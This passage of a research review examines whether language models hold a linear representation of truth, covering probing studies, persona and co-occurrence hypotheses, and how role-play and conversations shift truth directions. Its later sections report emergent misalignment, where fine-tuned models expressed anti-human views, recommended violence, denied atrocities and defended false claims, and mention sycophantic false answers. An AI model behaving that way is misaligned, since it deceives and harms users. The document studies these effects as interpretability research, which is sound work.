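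A less worrying explanation is that the models failed to understand some of the altered sentences. A typo in a city's name can remove the information needed to judge the claim, and automatic translation can introduce errors. When Haller and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether the simple statements were true, its performance fell more steeply than the probes' did. They found a similar decline on questions whose original versions the model had answered correctly, but this does not show that it understood the altered versions. A stronger test would keep only altered statements that the model can explain or paraphrase correctly. If probes still failed on those, the truth feature would depend on wording.

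### Several narrow notions or one general one?

The failures on negation now look like failures to isolate a general feature. Balanced training data cancels t_P, and in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B a probe can classify negated statements without being trained on any. The transfer from sums to cities also favours a general feature. The weak results on counting and altered wording do little to decide between the two readings, because a model cannot represent whether a statement is true if it has not worked out the answer or understood the sentence.

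Sycophancy is the best evidence that models have narrower notions of truth. Probes that work on definitions, facts and novels barely detect the false answers that chat models give to please a user, and training probes on those answers might work only by adding a separate feature. Erasure tests also show that some truth-related features are narrow. But narrow and general features can exist together. A model might check geography and arithmetic in different ways, then combine the results in a general feature that later layers use. People also check sums and capital cities in different ways, so having separate features for different subjects would not by itself show that the model's concept differs from the human one.

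The evidence therefore favours a broad feature in the middle layers of capable models, at least for simple statements on settled matters, with narrower features alongside it. But its breadth makes it less certain that the feature represents truth. "Peter Pan can fly" is true only in the story, and the ethical examples are true only in the sense that most people would agree with them. Like the statements about chromosomes, these are all things a reliable writer would assert in the right context.

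## Is the feature truth, or the mark of a truthful speaker?

If a language model encodes truth without being given labels for it, doing so probably helped it predict text. It may have helped because models learn to recognise the kinds of speaker who tell the truth, or because true statements tend to appear near other true statements. The difference matters because a feature that marks truthful speakers might not be a feature for truth.

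### The persona hypothesis

A model that repeated the most common answer to every question would be wrong wherever a misconception is more common than the truth. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggests how a model could do better.

1. Many speakers wrote the training text, from the BBC to conspiracy websites, and each has its own beliefs and style.
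2. Speakers who are right about one subject tend to be right about others. They also have other things in common, such as a formal style, so they form a cluster. Joshi and colleagues call what the cluster shares a truthful persona.
3. Recognising the cluster helps prediction. If a text reads like the work of a careful news organisation, its next claim about vaccines will probably match what such organisations write.
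4. The model therefore learns to infer the persona from the context, encodes it in its activations, and continues as that persona would.

A truth probe might then detect the persona. The hypothesis also implies that no such feature could form if truthful speakers had nothing in common. Joshi and colleagues define truth by consensus, counting text as truthful if it agrees with what most experts in a field accept. They leave open whether the persona represents truth or only superficial features of truthful text.

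### Evidence from questions and fine-tuning

If a model infers a persona from the context, its activations should show whether an answer will be truthful before the model has written it. Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca with TruthfulQA. They trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt for half the questions and tested them on the other half. The probe at the best layer reached about 65% F1, a score that penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Probing the finished answer worked only slightly better.

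Alpaca had not yet answered when the probe was applied, so the probe cannot have checked its answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that it detected the question's style or a false assumption in it. But it could also have detected how difficult the question was for Alpaca. Students can often tell which exam questions they will get wrong without thinking about who wrote them. The probe did better than guessing in five of the six largest topics, so it did not rely on topic alone. But difficulty also varies within a topic, so this result does not rule out difficulty as the explanation.

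Joshi and colleagues then fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the other 164. They also used 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, BIG-bench. The table gives the percentage of truthful answers.

| Fine-tuned on | TruthfulQA, automatic judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | BIG-bench, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 39.0 | 31.7 | 54.2 |
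| true answers | 74.4 | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| false answers | 9.8 | 6.7 | 30.7 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 | 15.2 | 45.3 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 | 21.3 | 49.2 |

The questions are factually unrelated. Learning that blood type does not affect personality does not help a model judge whether one cold day disproves climate change. Joshi and colleagues therefore argue that fine-tuning moved Alpaca towards a truthful or untruthful persona it had already learned. Training on ordinary questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO did not help, so the gain did not come from practice at answering questions. Training on a fifth of TruthfulQA also worked as well as training on four fifths, which makes sense if training only has to select an existing persona.

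The BIG-bench results are weaker. True answers raised the score by only 5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. As Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so Alpaca may partly have learned to disagree with the question. The effect of false answers carried over to BIG-bench, but a habit of agreeing with the question could partly explain that.

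More recent work supports the idea that fine-tuning can change the speaker a model imitates. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that how strongly a trained persona appears in new domains often follows a regular pattern across model families. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on answers that ranged from slightly wrong to nonsensical. The more wrong the answers, the more the model's activations shifted towards dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness. After training on maths, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% for the mildest errors and over 60% for the worst. Yet the models still gave the true answers higher probability in multiple-choice questions, so fine-tuning had changed what they wrote without erasing their information about what was true.

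### Truthful speakers in an invented arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues tested whether a truth feature depends on truthful speakers having something in common by training small transformers from scratch on equations attributed to invented speakers. They gave each operator two definitions, x + y + r₁ and x + y + r₂, with r₁ and r₂ chosen at random for that operator. They called the first definition true and the second false. If r₁ were 10 and r₂ were 25, the true answer for 3 and 2 would be 15 and the false answer would be 30.

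In one version, speakers A and B used the true definition of every operator at least 80% of the time, while C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other, each speaker was truthful about a different set of operators, so there was no truthful group. Joshi and colleagues trained probes on half the operators to predict, at the equals sign, whether the model's answer would be true, and tested them on the other half. The probes generalised better, and their scores varied much less, when there was a truthful group.

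Another test introduced speakers whose equations covered only three of the four operators. When the training data contained a truthful group, the model predicted that a speaker who was truthful about three operators would also be truthful about the fourth. Without such a group, it gave false answers even for the most truthful new speaker, because the most similar speaker in the training data had been wrong about the fourth operator.

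The model seemed to compute both answers and then select one based on the speaker. For one untruthful speaker, a probe recovered the true answer in 93% of cases and the false one in 96%. Probes for the answers to unrelated operations were right in 48% and 25% of cases.

These results show that models can group speakers and extend a group's habits to new cases, but not that the resulting feature represents truth, because "true" was only a name for one of two arbitrary definitions. If Joshi and colleagues had swapped the names, C and D would have become the truthful speakers without any change to the equations. Truth has other effects in real text, where an accurate claim about a city's location should agree with maps, timetables and travellers' reports.

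### Learning from neighbouring statements

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that does not require speakers to share a style. Its truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened. Among the events with a definite label, 2.1% had not happened. In 0.09% of pairs of events from the same article, neither event had happened, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But a correct report that a bridge did not collapse counts as an event that did not happen. The figures therefore show that denials cluster, which is weak evidence that false statements do.

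If the hypothesis is right, checking whether one statement is true helps a model predict the next statement. Suppose half of all texts are reliable and the other half fill in city names at random from a list of 1,000. The model has to predict the next word of a text that begins "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of Japan is". Its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual next word, so the loss is 0 bits if it gave that word a probability of 1.

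A model that ignores the first sentence should give "Tokyo" a probability of about 0.5 and every other name 0.0005. A model that checks the first sentence can give "Tokyo" nearly 1 if that sentence was right, and give every name 0.001 if it was wrong. The table shows the average loss in bits, ignoring the rare cases where a random name in the first sentence is correct.

| Model | First sentence right | First sentence wrong | Average |
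|---|---|---|---|
| ignores the first sentence | 1.0 | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| checks the first sentence | 0.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |

Checking saves one bit per prediction. If a share ρ of texts is reliable and the list of names is very long, the saving is

−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

This is largest when half the texts are reliable (ρ = 0.5). When 99% are reliable, it falls to 0.08 bits, so a truth feature would help the model less.

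Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on data of this kind, with 512 facts and ρ set to 0.99. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, but at first they gave the right answer even after a false statement. A linear probe began to separate true from false texts only after about 7,500 batches. Around the same time, the models became less confident in the right answer after a false statement. When every text was reliable, the separation never appeared in these models.

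A simplified version of the model shows how the separation can arise. The model adds what it has learned about the subject, such as France, to what it has learned about the stated answer, such as Paris. If the two match, parts of the sum cancel, leaving a shorter vector. The model then rescales every vector to length 1. One number in the vector marks the word's position and is always 1 before rescaling. With one choice of weights, the vector's squared length is 2 for a true statement and 6 for a false one, so rescaling changes the position number to 1/√2, or about 0.71, after a true statement and 1/√6, or about 0.41, after a false one. A threshold between these values separates true statements from false ones.

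In this model, a statement counts as true if it matches what the model has memorised, which is whatever appeared most often in training. A widespread misconception would also count as true.

Larger models behave in some of the ways the hypothesis predicts. In Llama-3-8B, the correct completion of a factual sentence was less than a quarter as probable after two false sentences as after two true ones. Moving activations along a truth direction tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. In Pythia-6.9B, truth became easier to decode as training went on. Between steps 3,000 and 143,000, the share of facts the model completed correctly rose from 24% to 88%, and the AUROC of a probe for the truth of the preceding text rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The two phases overlapped much more than in the small models, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling caused the separation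 in Pythia. They present their mechanism as one of several possible routes.

### Where the explanations differ

If truth probes detect a persona, the same claim should score differently in encyclopaedic prose and in an angry forum post. The model should also be able to predict from a question alone that the answer will be truthful, as Alpaca appeared to do. The co-occurrence explanation predicts neither result, because it doesn't involve style and a question usually makes no claim to check.

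The co-occurrence hypothesis predicts instead that models learn facts before they learn to separate true from false, and that the truth feature fails on facts they have not memorised. It also predicts that a truth feature can form even when true and false texts have the same style. The persona hypothesis requires truthful speakers to share some recognisable trait, although that trait could be that they agree about facts.

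A check of each statement against the model's memory explains the standard truth-probe experiments more easily than a truthful-speaker feature does. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" have the same style, and Garg's wording-only classifier did no better than chance on such statements. A model could still form a persona feature by inferring from the second sentence that the speaker is unreliable, but only after comparing the sentence with its stored information about Chicago.

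Even if the feature arises because true statements tend to occur together, it could still track the speaker's reliability. In Ravfogel and colleagues' training data, the two statements in a text are either both correct or both random. A probe could therefore detect either the truth of the last statement or the reliability of the whole text and get almost the same score.

### Does a feature's origin determine what it represents?

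A truth feature that a model learned from speakers' habits need not represent those habits. People also learn most of what they know from speakers they trust. A child may learn to use the word "true" from her teachers, but she can discover that a teacher was wrong, so her concept of truth is not "what my teachers say". The same could hold for a model, so its feature's content depends on what the feature responds to now and how the model uses it.

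Models can also learn which sources are reliable. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a Pythia model on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with one string always agreed with the rest of the training data, and those with the other never did. When the researchers later added new definitions, the model made more use of those with the reliable string. The effect was small. Because the strings had no prior meaning, the model must have learned their reliability from how well the definitions fitted the rest of the data.

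Style can work in the same way. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on conflicting biographies of invented people. The model favoured newspaper-style texts over novel-style ones in 63.9% of comparisons, and correctly spelled texts over misspelled ones in 59.5%. The preference for newspapers disappeared when the researchers added biographies in neutral styles that supported both versions equally, and it reversed when the added biographies supported the novels nine times as often. The model had apparently used formal style as a sign that a text would agree with others, and fine-tuning could change that association.

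This shows that a preference learned from style need not stay tied to style. But a claim can agree with other texts and still be false. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 open models favoured government and newspaper sources over individuals and social media when the sources conflicted. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse this preference, although repetition adds no evidence if every copy has the same origin.

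Training for prediction does not always favour truth over error either. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov then measured the correct solution's share of the probability given to it and all the possible wrong ones, so 50% meant no preference. With random errors, the share was 59.0% for the largest model in the main experiment. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it was 48.8%, and most of the shortfall came from differences in length. With a different kind of false rule, the share was 55.6%, and Krestnikov could not explain why the correct solution was still favoured.

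A predictor can therefore learn a consistent falsehood about as easily as the truth. In a larger body of text, such a falsehood might conflict with other things the model has learned, but the training data for these models contained nothing else to check it against. People raised on a consistent set of false beliefs face a similar problem, but they can still have the concept of truth.

### Separating the statement from its speaker

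The clearest test is to put both true and false statements in texts by reliable and unreliable speakers, then apply a truth probe at the end of each statement. The table gives the expected scores for two idealised features.

| Earlier statements | Final statement | Feature for the statement's truth | Feature for the speaker's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | Paris is in France. | high | high |
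| true | Chicago is in Canada. | low | mostly high |
| false | Paris is in France. | high | mostly low |
| false | Chicago is in Canada. | low | low |

The middle rows distinguish the two possibilities. A speaker feature may shift a little after the final statement, since one mistake is some evidence of unreliability, but it should still depend mainly on the earlier statements. The final statements should concern facts that the model reliably gets right. Otherwise, a reliable speaker's statement might justifiably change the model's answer.

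Researchers could make a similar comparison with style. They could reverse the model's preference for newspapers, as Li, Cao and colleagues did, and then apply an existing truth probe to plain statements about familiar facts. If the probe's scores barely changed, the truth feature would no longer depend on any stylistic cues that helped to form it.

Truth directions can be compared with an existing direction for honest speakers. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) instructed Llama-3.2-3B to answer as various honest characters, such as a fact checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. The activations for the two groups separated cleanly along one direction. Probes restricted to three directions derived from such characters also transferred better between most deception datasets than probes using all the activations. If truth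 probes merely detect an honest speaker, the direction that separates honest from deceptive characters should give similar results to a truth direction in the middle rows of the table.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues make a partial comparison of this kind. They taught models the same false facts using two kinds of training data. One kind came from a model instructed to assert the false fact, and the other described a coherent world in which it was true. Both kinds scored similarly on measures of traits such as dishonesty. After training, however, a truth probe usually ranked the false claim above the true one only for models trained on the coherent world. This suggests that the truth signal can change in ways that measures of speaker traits do not detect. But the comparison is indirect, because the trait scores came from running the training data through the original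 model, while the probe scores came from the fine-tuned models.

The test also needs true statements that sound false and false statements that sound true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models examples of obviously true and false claims, then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. As training progressed, the OLMo3 models alternated between answering according to what is true and what sounds true. Wen and colleagues measured answers, not activations, but a truth probe trained on the obvious claims could be tested the same way.

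Having a model play a character with false beliefs also separates the speaker from the statement. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), falsehoods that a historical character would have believed scored higher on a truth probe than other falsehoods, but still well below true statements.

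## Does the feature hold steady when the model plays a role?

An actor playing Aristotle can say that the Sun circles the Earth while judging the line false, because the actor's concept of truth does not depend on who is speaking. If a model's truth feature works the same way, a false claim should get a low score even when the model is playing someone who believes it.

The question matters for chat models because the assistant may be a role. Samuel Marks and colleagues proposed the persona selection model in 2026. It holds that predicting text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training makes it usually simulate the helpful assistant. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) suggest that a persona may affect more than what the model says. They cite an experiment on a direction that tracked how much the assistant liked a task. When the model took on an evil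 persona, the same direction tracked that persona's preferences, and writing a phishing email scored high. Based on experiments with Google's Gemma 3, they think the truth direction may also depend on the persona.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran those experiments in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They wrote yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They then trained a logistic regression probe on the activations at the answer word to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

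They measured the separation by subtracting the incorrect answer's score from the correct answer's score and adding up the differences over all questions. If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2 for the question about sound, that question adds 5 to the total. If "No" instead scored −1 and "Yes" scored 2, the question would subtract 3, because the probe would rank the wrong answer higher.

The researchers then put a short script before the questions. A user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model gives two wrong answers, including that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The probe separated correct from incorrect answers much less clearly after the announcement, and after the two examples it scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. A probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both results appeared in Qwen3-14B too.

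The probe may have learned which answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary conversations that is also the correct answer, so a probe trained only on them could learn either one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this problem with a game. The prompt states a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained to read the value from conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so its readings were almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1 on the same activations, so the model still encoded the value, although this probe may only have read a copy of what the prompt stated.

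Lampinen and colleagues used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data and kept the labels tied to the facts, so that the probe could no longer succeed by following the expected answer. The experiments that follow use this retrained probe.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers next replayed two longer conversations as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some traditions) and eventually calls itself a god.

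On general factual questions, the retrained probe kept scoring the correct answers higher throughout both conversations. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the ranking reversed. For example, the probe might at first score "No" higher than "Yes" as the answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and later score "Yes" higher. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as the table of its accuracy shows.

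| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| general facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| the model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not given |
| chakras | 77.8% | not given | not given | 0% |

The probe also reversed when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. The reversal appeared at the first layers where the probe worked reliably, about a third of the way through the model, and continued through the later layers.

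In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The probe's scores swung depending on which side was speaking. When the researchers ended the chakras conversation with the model criticising its earlier answers, the scores moved part of the way back. Changes this quick look more like switching roles than learning something new, and Lampinen and colleagues interpret them that way.

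Openly fictional text changed the probe's scores much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the scores for questions about it, and a story about a language model called Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect. So reading or writing unusual claims is not enough to reverse the probe. The model apparently has to make the claims in its own voice.

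Larger models were more susceptible to the reversal. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change, perhaps because it follows a conversation less well. Marks and Tegmark found that truth directions transfer better between topics in larger models, but this generality evidently does not make a direction more independent of the model's role.

Some of the reversals may be legitimate. The correct answer to "Do you experience qualia?" depends on who is being asked, just as "I am a naturalist" is true when Darwin says it but false when most people do. If the conversation has made "you" refer to a conscious character, "Yes" may be the correct answer about that character, in the way that "Peter Pan can fly" is correct about the story. In the debate, though, the speakers are copies of one model, so presumably both are conscious or neither is,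 and a speaker-independent feature should not reverse when the speaker changes. It should also classify "Chakras exist" the same way whoever is speaking.

Lampinen and colleagues used activations from just before the answer to find a direction for "Yes". Shifting Gemma's activations along it normally made the model more likely to answer "Yes", but after the chakras conversation, the same shift made it more likely to answer "No" to questions about chakras. The consciousness conversation did not reverse the effect.

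### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied roles whose beliefs differ from modern knowledge. They had Llama-3.3-70B and the smaller Qwen3-8B play ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character they collected 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One of Darwin's supposed beliefs is that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether.

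They trained their probes on Marks and Tegmark's statements and placed each test statement in the user's turn of a chat, reading the activations at its last token. To compare models, they converted each raw score s to a common scale:

(s − F) / (T − F),

where F and T are the average scores of known false and known true statements. The average false statement therefore scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

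The simplest way to create a role was to prompt Llama with a description of the character. Llama then answered every question about its name, birthplace and so on in character. Playing a role also shifted the truth probe's scores. For all 15 characters, falsehoods the character believed scored higher relative to those it rejected, but still lower than true statements.

Part of that trace may not depend on the particular character. In another test, the researchers used biographical questions and answers that suggested a character without naming one. Llama's scores for the believed falsehoods rose relative to the rejected ones even when the biographical facts came from the other characters, though the effect was about a quarter smaller. Any text that evokes the past may slightly raise the scores of old beliefs. In Qwen, only facts about the matching character had this effect.

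The models also seem to represent a character's beliefs separately from truth. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods the character believed from those it rejected, and it was 95.2% accurate. Its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The tests on different kinds of truth showed that angles can be misleading, but the truth probe's scores also support this separation. Its raw scores averaged 0.41 for truths the character would have accepted, −1.10 for believed falsehoods and −0.97 for rejected ones.

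The second probe may have detected something simpler than a character's beliefs. A language model wrote the two sets of falsehoods from different instructions, so differences in wording could help the probe tell them apart. More importantly, the truth probe barely distinguished the two sets. If it tracked what the character believed, it would have scored the believed falsehoods much higher than the others.

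### From playing a character to a different worldview

The researchers then compared three kinds of training that change the model itself.

Role fine-tuning used 300 questions with answers that another model had written in character. During testing, the fine-tuned model also got a prompt describing the character.

The deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a short document describing a character's voice and worldview. A second model writes answers that follow the document, and training makes the first model more likely to give answers like those than its own out-of-character ones. The next stage trains it on descriptions of itself written in character.

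The third kind of training produces emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. As Beckmann and Butlin recount, Betley and colleagues discovered this after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 samples of insecure code. The model then expressed anti-human views and recommended violence. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on bad medical advice instead, which made it give misaligned answers to 6% of their open-ended questions.

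To test how firmly the models held false claims, the researchers made each model state one and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. For instance, a model that had claimed the aether exists might be asked whether light needs something to travel through. The table gives the results for Llama. The first column of figures shows how much the probe scores of false statements rose, on a scale from 0 to 1.

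| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned characters were convincing but mostly superficial. Llama answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time, but it usually withdrew a character's false belief when challenged, often while staying in the role. It defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted. After training, the falsehoods the character believed scored 0.43 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.86 for those truths. Those falsehoods already had most of that score before training, perhaps because ideas that people once held sound more plausible than arbitrary falsehoods.

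After Open Character Training, Llama not only defended old errors more often but also denied modern truths more often, at a rate 37.5 percentage points above the original model's. In Qwen, probe scores rose by 0.04 after role fine-tuning, 0.09 after character training and 0.15 after emergent misalignment. The increases ranked in the same order in Llama.

The sizes of the changes in the table are hard to compare because they seem to be measured at different layers. The 0.12 for character training matches a figure given elsewhere in the paper for how much more the believed falsehoods rose than the rejected ones at layer 30. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56, where the result for character training is 0.20. That result also depends on the probe, since it is 0.04 with the original model's probe and 0.39 with the probe recalibrated for the trained model. The character-training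 effect survived when the researchers removed the direction separating believed from rejected falsehoods, so it does not seem to be merely a response to old-fashioned topics.

The rise also depended on the kind of statement. The 0.28 covers only denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, the two categories out of 13 that rose most. Averaged over all 13, the rise in Llama was about 0.11. For false statements about ordinary facts, such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", it was only 0.01, so the truth feature did not break down in general.

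The 56% defence rate, by contrast, covers all 13 categories, and the misaligned models often defended falsehoods about ordinary facts too. A model can evidently defend a claim without a change in the claim's truth score. Llama defended only 35% of the true statements it had made, so it was not simply standing by everything it had said.

Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. In Llama, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58, compared with 0.97 after role fine-tuning, although the 0.97 was measured at an earlier layer. Retraining the probe on the misaligned model does not explain the higher scores, because the rise was larger when the researchers scored the new activations with the original probe (0.48 for denials of atrocities and 0.56 for praise). The amount of training does not explain the contrast with role-play either. When both were trained on 7,049 examples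 with the same settings, the misaligned Llama defended 46% of its false claims, compared with 3% for a fine-tuned character.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview. A model could have a speaker-independent concept of truth despite such a change, just as people can have one despite holding false beliefs. Alternatively, the fine-tuning may have installed a villainous persona, and the feature may track what that persona accepts. Asking the misaligned model to play an honest historian, which the researchers did not try, could help decide between the two explanations. If denials of atrocities still had raised scores, the change would seem to be in the model rather than in the villainous persona.

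Other work makes it less likely that a simple change of worldview fully explains emergent misalignment. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues taught models single false facts, the most misaligned models were those in which the true version still scored well above the false one on a truth probe. Across 12 facts, the size of this gap correlated with the rate of misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. Misalignment therefore does not require a model to accept the claim it learned to assert, since its truth feature can still mark that claim as false. This does not contradict the higher scores for denials of atrocities, which the medical training did not cover.

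*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason to be careful about interpreting the rotated direction. It describes emergent misalignment as more brittle than earlier work implied and possibly due in part to the choice of data and evaluations. During its fine-tuning runs, internal changes went back and forth both when the model was becoming more aligned and when it was becoming less aligned, so a rotation is not necessarily specific to misalignment.

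### Why do the two studies seem to disagree?

A few exchanges could reverse the truth probe's classifications in Gemma, while training on hundreds of examples in the voice of a historical figure hardly affected those in Llama. The experiments differed in several ways at once.

| | Gemma conversations | Historical characters |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the role | the model's earlier turns | a prompt, biographical answers or fine-tuning |
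| Test items | questions about the conversation, some about the model itself | claims about science and history |
| Where the probe reads | "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn | the end of a statement in the user's turn |
| Probe training | general questions, with and without opposite day | plain true and false statements |

The topics explain at least some of the difference. Scores for general facts held steady in Gemma's long conversations, and most of the historical characters' errors also concern matters that are considered settled in modern texts. Whether a language model is conscious is disputed, so training may leave the model with a less firm answer that a conversation can overturn more easily. Before any conversation, Gemma's accuracy was 99% on general facts, 86% on consciousness and 78% on chakras. Neither study varied how settled a question was while holding everything else constant.

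Context length is a weaker explanation, because opposite day reversed Gemma's first probe within three exchanges, while 32 biographical questions and answers did not move the historical characters' beliefs into the range of true statements. The content of the earlier text may matter more. In the chakras conversation, the model had already argued for the kind of claim that the researchers then asked about, whereas the biographical answers conveyed who the character was without arguing for the aether. A long conversation in which Darwin defends the aether could have a larger effect, but Sturgeon and colleagues did not try one.

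Text that contradicts a model's knowledge can change its truth representations even when the model isn't playing a role. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) computed truth directions with and without a relevant passage in four chat models. The two directions were nearly at right angles in early layers and closest in the middle layers. They differed more when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when it agreed. But contradiction cannot fully explain the results for Gemma, because a story about people living inside the Sun also contradicts its knowledge and had little effect.

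The position of the probe may matter as well. A model may encode whether an answer suits the character it is playing when it says "Yes" in its own turn, whereas at the end of a statement in the user's turn it has not yet given an answer. Sturgeon and colleagues partly checked this by moving their statements into the model's turn, and their results did not change significantly. But these were full statements, not one-word answers, so the check does not show what their probe would do at Gemma's "Yes".

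Finally, the researchers trained their probes differently. Including opposite day in the training data teaches a probe to ignore that one instruction, perhaps by adding a feature that helps only on opposite day, but it doesn't necessarily teach the probe to ignore every role. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows how much depends on the training data. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, each trained with a different prompt, were both perfect on conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Lampinen and colleagues trained their probe only on general questions, so it might have missed a steady signal in Gemma for the disputed ones.

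Until someone tests these explanations separately, the evidence for a speaker-independent feature is strongest for settled facts, where the feature held steady through long conversations in Gemma and historical roles in Llama. For disputed questions and claims about the model itself, the direction that Lampinen and colleagues found changes with the role, as we would expect if it represented the answer that fits the current speaker.

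The most direct comparison would use a single conversation in which a model, playing Darwin, defends the aether for many turns. Researchers could then apply both kinds of probe at both positions. If only the probe's output at "Yes" reversed, the role would be changing how the model represents its answer, but not whether it represents the statement as true. If the output at the end of a plain statement also reversed, the role would be changing whether the model represents even a settled fact as true.

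## Does the feature follow human opinion or the model's own world model?

On settled facts, truth features mostly changed little while models played roles. But a fact usually counts as settled when nearly everyone who knows the subject accepts it, so a feature that represents what people in general would say could also change little. To tell whether a feature follows human opinion or the model's own world model, researchers need statements on which the model's information conflicts with what people would say.

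### Three targets that usually agree

A probe could follow the facts, human opinion, or the model's world model, which is what the model has learned about the world and uses to make predictions. Suppose doctors believe that a drug is safe, while a model trained on thousands of case reports predicts that many patients will react badly to it. "This drug is safe" is then true according to human opinion but false according to the model's world model. If the reactions turn out to have another cause, the doctors were right.

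The three targets agree so often that ordinary test scores barely separate them. Suppose people are wrong about 30 of 1,000 true-or-false statements, and the model's information is wrong about 40, including 20 that people also get wrong. The table shows how three perfect probes, one for each target, would score.

| The probe follows | Accuracy against the facts | Accuracy against human labels |
|---|---|---|
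| the facts | 100% | 97% |
| human opinion | 97% | 100% |
| the model's world model | 96% | 97% |

The last figure is 97% because people and the model disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens on 10 + 20 = 30 statements.

Researchers have to grade probes with labels that people supply. Here the probe for human opinion scores higher against those labels, because the probe for the facts is marked wrong on the 30 statements where it corrects a human error. Removing every statement that anyone might dispute doesn't solve the problem, because the two probes give identical answers on the other 970. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their undisputed statements have this limitation. A small test set can also miss the human errors entirely. A random sample of 50 from the 1,000 statements would include none of the 30 about one time in five.

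Labelling statements by what the model knows would avoid the problem, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that there is no well-defined procedure for doing so. Researchers can label statements only by what they themselves know, or by what they think the model knows.

No probe can match the facts in every case, because a model's activations contain only what it has learned or can work out from the prompt. Likewise, a person who calls a statement true relies on their own picture of the world, which may be mistaken. If a model shares the human concept of truth, we should therefore expect its truth feature to follow its own world model, and to differ from human opinion wherever the model has better information or makes different errors.

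### Burns's guess about present and future models

In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge …” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, an essay that accompanied the paper introducing CCS, Burns (2022) guessed that the only truth-like features in the language models of the time corresponded very roughly to "what a human would say is true". He also said that the CCS paper did not show that the method could tell a model's beliefs from what a human would say.

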